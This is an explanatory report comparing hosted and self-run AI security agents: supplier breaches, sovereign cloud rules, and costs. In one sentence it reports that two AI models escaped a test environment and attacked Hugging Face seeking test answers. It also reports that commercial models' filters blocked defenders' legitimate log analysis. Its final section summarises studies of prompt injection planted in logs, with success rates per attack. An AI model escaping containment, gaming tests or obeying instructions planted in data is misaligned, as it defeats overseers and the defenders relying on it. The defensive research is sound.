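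The figures are invented, so the model is not evidence that hosting halves losses or that a provider is breached once in 200 years. It also makes self-defence look better than it is by treating the 1,000 organisations as independent, when in practice they buy the same firewalls and run the same operating systems. Most of Akira's victims, for example, had SonicWall devices. A flaw in one popular product could affect hundreds of organisations within weeks, so the true standard deviation for self-defence is well above 4.4. The model also leaves out mass failures that involve no intruder, such as the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in July 2024.

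### How intruders have used providers

Attackers' oldest route into clients' networks is through the provider's staff. In a campaign that investigators named Cloud Hopper, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security emailed infected attachments to employees of managed service providers, stole administrators' passwords and used the providers' ordinary connections to enter clients' networks. A US indictment of two alleged members dates the campaign to about 2014, but PwC and BAE Systems did not describe it publicly until April 2017. The intruders were hard to notice because they used administrators' accounts on connections meant for administrators. Criminals still try this route. Sophos describes a January 2025 email that falsely warned a managed service provider's administrator of a login from a new address and linked to a page that harvested credentials for a ransomware group.

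Intruders can also exploit a flaw in the provider's tools. Kaseya sells VSA, which managed providers use to administer clients' computers. On 2 July 2021, just before a US holiday weekend, the ransomware group REvil used a flaw to bypass the login on VSA servers and sent clients' machines a fake update that encrypted their files. Kaseya's instructions had told users to exempt VSA's working folders from antivirus scans, so trust in the tool helped hide the attack. REvil broke into only VSA servers that providers ran themselves. Kaseya found no compromise of its hosted version, which it switched off as a precaution.

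A similar attack in November 2026 went through ScreenConnect, a remote-support tool from the software company ConnectWise. According to IT Masters Mag's *Ataque a ScreenConnect compromete casi 300 equipos*, an intruder used several cloud-hosted ScreenConnect panels to install remote-control software on at least 288 machines. The security firm Huntress, which discovered the attack, found that the intruder compromised about a third of the machines in the first ten minutes. Huntress linked the attack to another company's add-on, which bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and multi-factor authentication by accepting a blank access key if the administrator had never set one. According to *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks*, by ConnectWise's competitor Splashtop, most of the installations Huntress found were legitimate leftovers from old projects.

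In several recent cases, intruders stole a key or token that the provider's software uses, so customers' passwords and login codes offered no protection. In December 2024, the remote-support software company BeyondTrust found that intruders had a key to its hosted service. They used the key to reach workstations and unclassified documents at the US Treasury. In August 2025, another group stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat assistant for sales websites owned by the company Salesloft. The tokens gave the group access to customers' Salesforce databases, which it copied and searched for more passwords and keys. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which had connected Drift to their customer records.

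If a provider stores valuable customer data, an intruder may not need to enter any customer's systems. SonicWall kept backup copies of customers' firewall settings, which include network rules and encrypted passwords. In September 2025 it said that intruders had obtained the files of fewer than 5% of its firewall customers. That first count was too low, as first counts often are, and three weeks later SonicWall said the intruders had obtained the files of every customer that had used the backup service.

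### The ConnectWise breach of October 2026

Of these cases, the theft of a ConnectWise credential involved the access most like that of a hosted security agent. ConnectWise Cloud Backup, formerly SkyKick, copies mail and files from Microsoft 365 so that managed providers can restore them for clients. It relies on standing permission from each client to read and write data. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that one stolen credential worked in every organisation that had given this permission. On 15 October, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, someone used it to enter customers' accounts a few seconds apart in a fixed order, which suggests a script with a list of targets.

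Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to 162 tenants. It also found sign-in activity at nearly 1,000, with more than 300 successes, but had not established that the same intruder was responsible for all of it. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents search for ways into a network and exploit them.

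The same campaign included ordinary password guessing. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations all failed. With the stolen application credentials, the agents tried more than 2,250 tenants and at one point signed in over 200 times in under four minutes. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) gives the speed of the attack on the tenants as 2,900 attempts a minute, but that was the rate of the failed password guessing.) Microsoft did not say how many tenants the group compromised. According to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, Microsoft found that most of the wider campaign's targeting failed, but that in several instances the group gained privileged access in less than three hours.

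In one tenant, an intruder who came in through a backup service used a ConnectWise application's own access to make it a global administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft 365. Within about five minutes, the intruder had added new credentials to two other trusted applications. One belonged to the security provider, Huntress, so the intruder gained Huntress's permissions in that tenant. The new credentials would have worked until 2028, long after ConnectWise had shut its applications down. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that Huntress found and removed the credential.

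ConnectWise says it discovered the problem on 15 October. It disabled the applications on 17 October but could not tell which customers the intruders had entered, because it cannot see into their tenants, so every managed provider had to check its own clients. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* quotes the company's warning that disabling the connections "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant". Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, reports that more than 2,300 partners lost the service until 28 October, and that a couple of accounts in the company's test environment had lacked two-factor authentication. When it first described the attack, ConnectWise had not established how the credential leaked. In May 2025 it had reported an earlier intrusion by a state-backed group, which affected "a very small number" of ScreenConnect customers, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack on ConnectWise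 believed to be nation-state threat actor*.

### What the record can support

The victim counts below come mostly from the companies themselves, the firms that investigated the breaches and, for Cloud Hopper, the US Justice Department and Reuters.

| Case | Access abused | Known victims | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hopper, from about 2014 | Administrators' accounts at managed providers | At least eight providers, one of which had affected clients in at least 12 countries | Up to several years |
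| Kaseya, July 2021 | Servers that send commands to clients' machines | Fewer than 60 providers and 1,500 of their clients | Hours |
| BeyondTrust, December 2024 | Key to a hosted remote-support service | 17 customers | Start not public; three days from first suspicion to confirmation |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for customers' Salesforce databases and a few email accounts | More than 700 organisations | 12 days after the data theft began, and about five months after the first entry to Salesloft |
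| SonicWall, September 2025 | Stored firewall settings | Every customer of the backup service | Start not public |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October 2026 | Application credential for Microsoft 365 | At least 162 tenants | Same day as the main sweep; two more days to disable the applications |
| ScreenConnect add-on, November 2026 | Remote-support panels | 288 machines at 48 organisations in the first wave | Start of access not public; all 288 machines fell within about 90 minutes |

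The scenario critics describe has happened, including to companies whose business is security. These cases don't give a breach rate, because nobody has counted the providers that had no breach in the same years. The share of customers affected also varies widely. Kaseya estimated that its customers look after at least 800,000 small businesses, so REvil reached fewer than one in 500 of them, while the SonicWall intruders took the files of everyone who had used the service. Some of these cases belong in the fourth row of the model's table and others in the second.

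None of the seven cases was a takeover of a security agent. Most involved tools for remote support, management or backup. These tools have some of the same permissions as a security agent, but their makers may protect them differently. The ConnectWise case also partly supports hosting, because pooled telemetry let Huntress see the same application behaving strangely at many customers.

In response to the attack, Huntress now automatically disables compromised applications in customers' tenants (Huntress, 2026). When it confirms that attackers are using an internet address or hosting service, it can block sign-ins from there the same day for every eligible customer that has opted in. The company says it has visibility across nearly 300,000 businesses. These features would probably have limited the damage in October, but they also increase what an intruder could do by taking over Huntress.

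### Contractors and suppliers of a model company

The company that supplies an agent's AI model has its own contractors and software suppliers. In 2026, outsiders gained access at Anthropic through both.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter. The Next Web adds that the group used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased models, and proved its access with screenshots and a live demonstration.

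The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member employed by a contractor that does evaluations for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A contractor's login should not be enough to open a restricted model, but in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, an executive at the security company RunSafe says the users reportedly only had to change a model name. If so, the contractor's environment checked who was logging in but not which models that person could use.

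Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The reference to a report suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic learned of the access from outside. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. No public evidence confirms either the source's statement or Anthropic's. The group gained access to a model but, as far as anyone has reported, not to any customer's data, so the case provides little evidence about the safety of telemetry. It does suggest that a company's limits on who may use a system can fail at a contractor on the first day.

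The second intrusion began as a permitted test. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting service, took part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, then turned to the sales and administrative software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral's AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal Slack messages. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post article, says that some of these messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

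Cathedral switched to a softer target at about the same time as it brought in the agents. The change of target may explain most of its success, so the story does not establish that agents succeeded where people had failed.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as narrower, saying that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access "the same day". The statement is unclear on whether that means the day of the alert or the day of the report. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*, Anthropic switched off the affected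 software until its makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws.

The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both had a stake in the outcome, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He told the Post that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, but that the whole industry has trouble with third-party applications connected to corporate systems. Opet had made a similar criticism 18 months earlier.

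### Verizon's third-party figures

Critics of outside access most often quote figures from the annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, the telecoms company. The report found that a third party was involved in 15% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 30% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. These figures measure involvement, so they do not show that suppliers now cause almost half of all breaches.

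Verizon's definition is much broader than that. It covers intruders who enter through a supplier, thefts of data that a supplier holds, and breaches through a flaw in another company's software. Suppose a firm runs its own remote-access device on its premises and gives no outsider access, but forgets to install the manufacturer's patch. If an intruder exploits the flaw, the breach can count as involving a third party. The category therefore includes much of what goes wrong with self-run systems.

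The figures are also shares of all breaches, so they can rise even if the number of third-party breaches does not. Suppose 15 of 100 breaches in one year involve a third party. If better login security then cuts the other 85 to 35, the third-party share doubles to 30%. Measuring the risk of security providers would require dividing the number of breaches that began at such a provider by the number of organisations that use one. The headline percentages include neither number. They are better evidence for the weaker claim that organisations increasingly suffer from faults in software and services they did not build.

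### Self-run systems fail too

Supporters of hosting reply that attackers also break into organisations without going through a provider. Microsoft (2026) has seen one ransomware group, Storm-1175, exploit more than 16 vulnerabilities since 2023 in internet-facing products, including Exchange mail servers and Ivanti remote-access devices. The group strikes after a flaw is disclosed but before owners install the patch. It has gone from first access to full encryption in under 24 hours, according to The Record, so an organisation that patches once a month would often be too late.

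ScreenConnect allows a closer comparison because customers can use ConnectWise's hosted version or run the product on their own servers, as Help Net Security's *Unpatched ScreenConnect servers open to attack (CVE-2026-3564)* explains. Sophos reported that when a critical flaw emerged in 2024, the hosted version was protected within hours, while self-run servers stayed at risk until somebody upgraded them. Similarly, during the attacks of November 2026, ConnectWise disabled the suspect add-ons in the hosted environments but had to ask other customers to do it themselves. Splashtop says that attacks on neglected self-run servers were continuing on 16 November, when ConnectWise declared its investigation complete.

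Hosting clearly allows faster repairs, but that does not make it safer overall, since the intruder of 11 November also worked through cloud-hosted panels. The Kaseya case does not clearly support either side, because the managed providers ran VSA on their own servers, but the businesses that lost their files had given someone else's server power over their machines.

The reply also misses part of the objection, which does not depend on self-run systems being safer on average. An organisation with a vulnerable server can patch it, put it behind a firewall or unplug it. The ConnectWise customers had no flaw to patch, because the intruder used an approval they had given deliberately. Self-run products can also produce mass losses, since attackers scan the whole internet for a single flaw, but each owner has some chance to protect its system. The public evidence does not show how much that chance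 reduces losses.

The best data would come from products that customers can either use as a hosted service or run themselves. For each customer and year, researchers would record who ran the product, who monitored it, and the organisation's size and industry. For each compromise, they would record how the attacker got in, how long detection took, the cost, and how many other organisations the same event hit. Vendors know who runs each product, and insurers know the losses. A vendor that withdraws its self-run version would provide an especially fair test, because careful and careless customers would have to move to the hosted one at the same time.

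Even with good data, it would take years to estimate how often the rarest failures happen. In the model above, hosting has lower average losses only if the yearly chance of a total fall is below about 1.5%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 200 provider-years without a total fall, such as 40 providers over five years. Partial breaches are more common, so researchers could learn from them faster if providers had to report, for each breach, the number of customers whose systems the intruder could access and the number whose systems the intruder entered.

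## The case for running the system under one's own control

An organisation that runs its own security agent does not give any provider standing access, so a breach at a provider cannot spread to it the way the ConnectWise breach spread to customers. The organisation also keeps control of its telemetry, and no outside company decides what the agent may examine.

A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models and datasets, showed why that last freedom can matter. An AI-driven intruder got in through a malicious dataset and spread over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the model companies' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish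 a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the intruder was two of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to their tests.

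Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable local model vetted and ready before an incident. That was easier for Hugging Face than it would be for most organisations, since it already employs AI engineers and owns suitable hardware.

### Three ways to keep control

"Under one's own control" can mean three different arrangements, which remove different parties from the chain of trust.

| Where the agent runs | Who drops out | Who remains |
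|---|---|---|
| On the customer's premises, with an open-weight model and the customer's own staff | The managed provider, the cloud company and the model company | Makers of the sensor, other software and hardware |
| In the customer's own cloud account | The managed provider or vendor as host of the data and holder of the credentials | The cloud company, the software's maker, and the model company if the agent calls a hosted model |
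| In a cloud under the customer's own country's law | Foreign owners and foreign courts, if the cloud company is truly independent of them | A domestic cloud company and its staff, plus any outside vendor or model company |

An organisation can combine them, for example by opening its own account with a domestic cloud company. It can also undo the benefit by giving the vendor remote access for support.

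None of the three would end the dependence on Microsoft in the payroll clerk's case. The stolen session was in Microsoft 365, so even an agent running on the customer's premises would have to get its records from Microsoft and ask Microsoft to end the session. Local control is most useful to organisations whose important systems are also local, such as factories, hospitals with their own servers, and armed forces.

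### Where the agent should live

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a trade-off between local and remote agents. An agent that runs on the network it defends is easy for an intruder to steal and take apart, and it has to be small enough not to exhaust the machines it protects. An agent in a separate data centre is easier to guard and can be much larger, but attackers may interfere with its link to the network. Lohn and colleagues expected that larger local agents might need their own clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, and that these would be expensive and hard to manage.

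The report's description of the technology is now out of date. It found no autonomous defence system in operational use and judged that the goal was years away. The agents it described learned by trial and error in simulated networks. The winner of one competition defended thirteen computers and had about 21,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Today's large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and companies sell agents that suspend accounts without human approval.

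The trade-off has changed too. Stealing an agent matters less if anybody can download its model, although the customer's detection rules and instructions are still worth stealing. But an attacker with the same model can rehearse against it, for example by rewording a malicious inbox rule until the model classifies it as harmless. The size limit has become more severe, because no ordinary laptop can run the largest models. "Local" therefore usually means a server elsewhere in the building, and an intruder may be able to cut the connection to that too.

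Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, argued for putting the agent on the machine it defends. Sophisticated malware may start by blocking or faking the machine's communications with a remote monitoring centre, so that the centre receives either no data or false data showing a healthy machine. The argument mainly concerns vehicles, industrial robots and military systems, which have no expert on board and may need a response within seconds. The agent would have to plan its own countermeasures and hide, because malware designed to counter such agents will try to destroy it.

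Kott also conceded that a resident agent would be less capable than a good remote centre and might lose to strong malware. He proposed that the two coexist, with a clear protocol for handing over responsibility. In an office, a sensor could use simple local rules to isolate a laptop when it loses contact, while a larger model elsewhere investigates. For ordinary organisations, the right lesson from Kott seems to be that some defence must work without a link, though the whole agent need not be local.

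### Foreign law and foreign staff

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a warrant or similar order, demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if it is stored abroad. The German trade article *Cloud* reports that a University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that this covers data in EU data centres. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's head of legal affairs whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never hand over French citizens' data under such an order without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

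If the customer holds the encryption keys, a legal demand to the provider for stored files may yield only encrypted data. This offers less protection with a security agent, which has to read logs unencrypted, though confidential computing may reduce the exposure. An organisation that keeps its telemetry on its own systems can still receive a court order, but it will know about the order and can contest it. A small firm is much more likely to be harmed by a ransomware group than by a foreign prosecutor. Foreign legal demands are a more serious concern for ministries, defence contractors and companies that compete with firms close to a foreign government.

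The United States applied similar reasoning in June 2024, when its Commerce Department banned the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to American customers and, from 29 September, from updating existing installations. The department argued that Russia could compel Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, and that the software's high privileges would let Kaspersky install malicious code or withhold updates. Its case rested more on what Russian law and the software would allow than on a proven act of sabotage. Kaspersky replied that the decision reflected the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns, and that it had offered to let a trusted third party check its products.

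Kaspersky's software ran on customers' own computers, but they still had to trust the company. A self-run agent with automatic updates has the same weakness. The customer can reduce it by testing each update before installing it, but that takes skill and leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

Domestic ownership can also hide foreign involvement. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department required people who handled such data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the foreign engineers' commands into the system. One contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, and many escorts lacked the expertise to judge what they were entering. A former Microsoft engineer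 who had worked on the arrangement said the escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious.

Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal review process checked requests. It also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department. The plan did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department's systems in July. In September, ProPublica reported new rules under which foreign staff must come from "non-adversarial countries" and escorts must understand the technology. Logs must identify the foreign worker and the escort, and record their countries of origin and the commands.

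No public evidence shows that any of the engineers abused the arrangement. But senior officials did not know who was writing the commands, even though the provider was an American company serving the US military under US law. A rule about where data is stored or who owns the provider would not have told them.

### What a sovereign cloud guarantees

A "sovereign cloud" is a cloud service whose provider promises to keep data, and sometimes operations and ownership, under one country's or region's control. In the weakest versions, the provider promises only where the data will be stored. Amazon's European version stores data only in the region and keeps it separate from Amazon's other regions, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*, but Amazon remains subject to the CLOUD Act.

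The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets sovereignty criteria for the EU institutions' own cloud purchases. Several are directly relevant to a security agent. They favour services where only the customer controls cryptographic access to its data, where security operations centres work exclusively under EU jurisdiction, and where the customer or an EU authority can oversee logs and alerts directly. They also cover whether the provider could write and apply security patches without a foreign vendor, and keep running securely if that vendor withdrew its support. Each service gets a level from SEAL-0 (exclusive foreign control) to SEAL-4 (no critical dependency outside the EU).

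The Commission used the framework in April 2026 to award four contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), three winners reached SEAL-3. The fourth, led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2 and partly relies on Google Cloud technology that EU companies operate. None reached SEAL-4, which requires a European supply chain from chips to software. The announcement describes SEAL-3 services as "immune" from supply disruption by foreign parties, but the framework allows such parties "marginal control" at that level, so the framework's wording is the safer guide for a buyer.

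The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would apply a related scheme to public bodies across the EU. An annex defines four "Union assurance levels". The last column below gives the Commission's expected shares of public-sector use.

| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff and support | Foreign software | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | No specific limit | 70% |
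| 2 | Allowed if safeguards prevent foreign access to data and foreign disruption | In the EU | Code audits, and blocks on remote features that could disrupt systems | 20% |
| 3 | Banned, except from countries the Commission approves | EU citizens in the EU | As level 2 | 9% |
| 4 | Banned | EU citizens in the EU | No foreign control over how the software develops | About 1% |

At levels 1 to 3, all customer data, including telemetry, must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. A hosted agent that sends log lines to a model in the United States would therefore normally fail even level 1. The level 2 rule on remote features could be even harder for security products to meet, because a strict auditor could treat a sensor's control plane as a feature the provider must block. The annex does not explain how a foreign-made sensor could pass without losing much of its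 use.

Foreign control would remain in several places. The law firm William Fry notes that the lower two levels stay open to the large American cloud companies, and the Commission estimates that those levels cover about 90% of use. According to Agence Europe, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the CLOUD Act makes level 3 difficult for American companies. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a critical report by the European think tank Open Future, points out that the Commission could later approve a foreign country for level 3, and that the scheme does not cover hardware. Users at every level would still have to trust whoever makes the processors and their built-in software.

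None of this was law in late 2026. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated on 18 November, still lists the act as a proposal. The two members of Parliament in charge of it presented a draft report on 11 November. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that they fear "label shopping" between member states and want common standards with accredited auditors. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, their draft would also extend the higher levels to critical activities of private operators in sectors such as energy and health. Parliament has not yet adopted a position.

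Opponents say the change would cost far more than the Commission estimates. ITPro reports an estimate of €115 billion over ten years, 69% of it for rewriting software, against the Commission's upper figure of €18 billion. A trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for the higher estimate.

### Models, machines and people

An organisation that wants to do without a model company needs an open-weight model, and the best of these trail the best hosted ones. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, when the next version, GLM-5.3, was the leading open-weight model on its index. The gap seems to have narrowed since 2025, though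 the two organisations use different tests.

AISI's tests mostly measure how well a model attacks, and its simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results do not show how well a model would judge whether the payroll clerk was travelling. A self-run agent at the end of 2026 can probably use a model about as strong as the best hosted ones of that spring, when companies were already selling agents that triaged alerts. That should be enough for routine work. The gap between self-run and hosted models matters more against an attacker with a newer model, or in a search for weaknesses like the one AISI ran on its own platform.

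Besides protecting privacy, downloading a model means that no provider can change or withdraw it, as AISI notes. But the lack of restrictions that helped Hugging Face also helps criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation. GLM-5.2's Chinese origin may worry some buyers, although the comparison with Kaspersky is imperfect because a file of weights has no update channel and sends no data to its maker by itself. Still, nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out a weakness that its maker trained into it.

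The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 700 billion parameters at one byte each needs about 700 gigabytes, plus memory for the logs it reads. A server with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs has 1,128 gigabytes. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would reduce its requirement to about 350 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. A commenter under Hugging Face's disclosure claims that four of Nvidia's small "Spark" machines can run GLM-5.2 for forensic work. This might be enough to investigate an attack afterward, but continuous monitoring of a large network needs more speed.

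A rough calculation shows how costs differ between small and large organisations. It assumes that a hosted managed service costs $20 per employee a month at a firm of 80 people and $10 at a firm of 20,000, and that each member of security staff costs $150,000 a year. To run the system itself, the small firm needs five analysts to fill one post around the clock, plus an engineer. The large firm has fifteen analysts and four engineers, or five staff if it outsources. A GPU server costs $400,000, lasts four years and uses $20,000 a year in power and cooling. The small firm buys two in case one fails, and the large firm buys four. Sensors and log software cost $5 per employee a month.

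| Yearly cost | 80 employees | 20,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | $19,000 | $2.4 million |
| Staff kept alongside it | None | $750,000 |
| Hosted total | $19,000 | $3.2 million |
| Staff for a self-run system | $900,000 | $2.9 million |
| GPU servers | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| Sensors and log software | $5,000 | $1.2 million |
| Self-run total | $1.1 million | $4.5 million |

Running the system itself costs the small firm about 60 times as much, and the large firm about 1.4 times as much. The prices are assumptions, but no plausible change to them would close the gap for the small firm, because most of its cost is staff.

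The small firm could save on hardware by renting time on a GPU server in its own cloud account. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $46 for 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) at the developer's advertised price. If an investigation takes half a million tokens, it costs 23 cents, and twenty a day would cost about $1,700 a year. At that price, the firm's two servers would break even only at about 2,900 investigations a day, if they could handle that many. But even if the firm rented the model and employed one person instead of six, with nobody on duty at night, it would spend about $157,000 a year, eight times the price of the hosted service.

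### When local control makes things worse

The main objection is that many organisations would run such a system badly. Someone has to keep it patched, and the time available is shrinking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. As with ScreenConnect, owners of self-run systems have to install each repair themselves. When Chinese state-linked hackers attacked Microsoft's SharePoint document software in July 2025, they hit organisations that ran it on their own servers, while Microsoft's hosted version was unaffected. Those organisations had not escaped Microsoft's foreign staff either, since ProPublica found that engineers in China had supported the self-run version for years. (Microsoft said that a US-based engineer supervised them, and that it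 was moving the work elsewhere.)

A local agent also runs on the network it protects, so an intruder who gains control of that network may be able to switch off the agent, delete its logs or take its credentials. An outside service keeps a copy of the evidence where the intruder cannot easily reach it. The owner of a local system can copy its logs to separate storage that nobody can overwrite, but a neglected system is unlikely to be set up this way.

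An organisation can be safer running its own defence even if it is less skilled than a provider at stopping everyday attacks. In the earlier model of mass losses, about half of a hosted customer's 1% yearly risk came from the chance that the provider itself would be compromised. An organisation that cut its own yearly risk to 0.8% would therefore be safer on its own, even though the provider's ordinary defence reduced the risk from everyday attacks to 0.5%.

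Controlled attacks could show which organisations are good enough at defence to run their own agents. Testers would run the same simulated intrusions, at random hours, against organisations of similar size that use hosted or self-run agents. They would record whether the defenders contained each intrusion before it reached a chosen target, and how many innocent accounts they disabled in the process. If hosted defenders contained 80% and self-run ones 60%, about 80 organisations in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The testers should also record staffing and patching delays, because the average could hide large differences between organisations, such as a bank that defends itself better than any provider could and a clinic that is months behind on server updates.

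## Whether an AI agent adds risk to outside access

A provider's permissions stay the same whether a human analyst, a fixed program or an AI agent uses them. Some security specialists therefore treat an agent as one more user to restrict. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends giving agents that read logs and alerts no power to change anything, giving each its own identity with minimal permissions, and having a person approve high-impact actions. An organisation could apply the same rules to a new employee. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that human insiders can also do damage through honest mistakes.

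Others think that agents bring new ways to fail. Lazer and colleagues argue that most current controls are designed for AI systems that run briefly, do a narrow job or have a person in the loop, whereas agents run continuously and keep long-term memories. Agents also interpret language, so an attacker could talk one into a new task, which is impossible with a fixed program. Attackers can deceive human analysts too, but usually only one at a time. A provider can run the same agent at every customer at once, so one deception could work at many of them.

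Access control determines which powers an agent has, but not how well it uses them. An agent needs some dangerous powers to contain intrusions. Even an agent that cannot change anything can do harm by reporting that a real intrusion is harmless.

### Instructions hidden in telemetry

Attackers can write in a log without breaking into it. A web server records the address a visitor requests, and a login system may record whatever someone types as a user name. The agent then reads this text as evidence. A language model receives the provider's instructions and the log as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a study of a real company's systems, lists the possible results as suppressed detections, investigations of decoys, agents that cannot reach a conclusion, and tools that act for the attacker.

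Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as a security analyst to label log entries as malicious or harmless, summarise them, and recommend a response. They planted text in 120 malicious entries for each combination of task, attack and defence. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. False claims of authority succeeded in 68% of cases when the model had no defences. In summaries, text that imitated the structure of the log succeeded 96% of the time, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down.

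Defences cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes attacks that almost never worked, and a competent attacker would choose a more effective one, so the table shows the most effective attack for each task.

| Task | No defence | Log text marked as untrusted | Marked, and suspicious phrases removed | Marked, and answers limited to fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
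| Summarise an entry | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Limiting the answers was the best defence on average, but in the labelling task the best attack was about twice as effective against it as against marking the text alone. The logs were synthetic, and the model was already old and could not use tools, so the rates are not reliable estimates for current products.

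*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that issue commands to repair faults in cloud systems. The test software intercepted the commands before they took effect. Each model had 160 runs with planted commands. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54%, GPT-4o in 53%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the prompt told the models to investigate without making repairs, Llama still followed the planted command in 30% of runs, and the others in fewer than 2%.

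Despite its result of zero, Sonnet issued dangerous commands of its own in 19% of runs, although it detected the planted text in 72%. It issued none when the logs were harmless, so the planted text probably influenced it. Microsoft's commercial filter caught only one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log.

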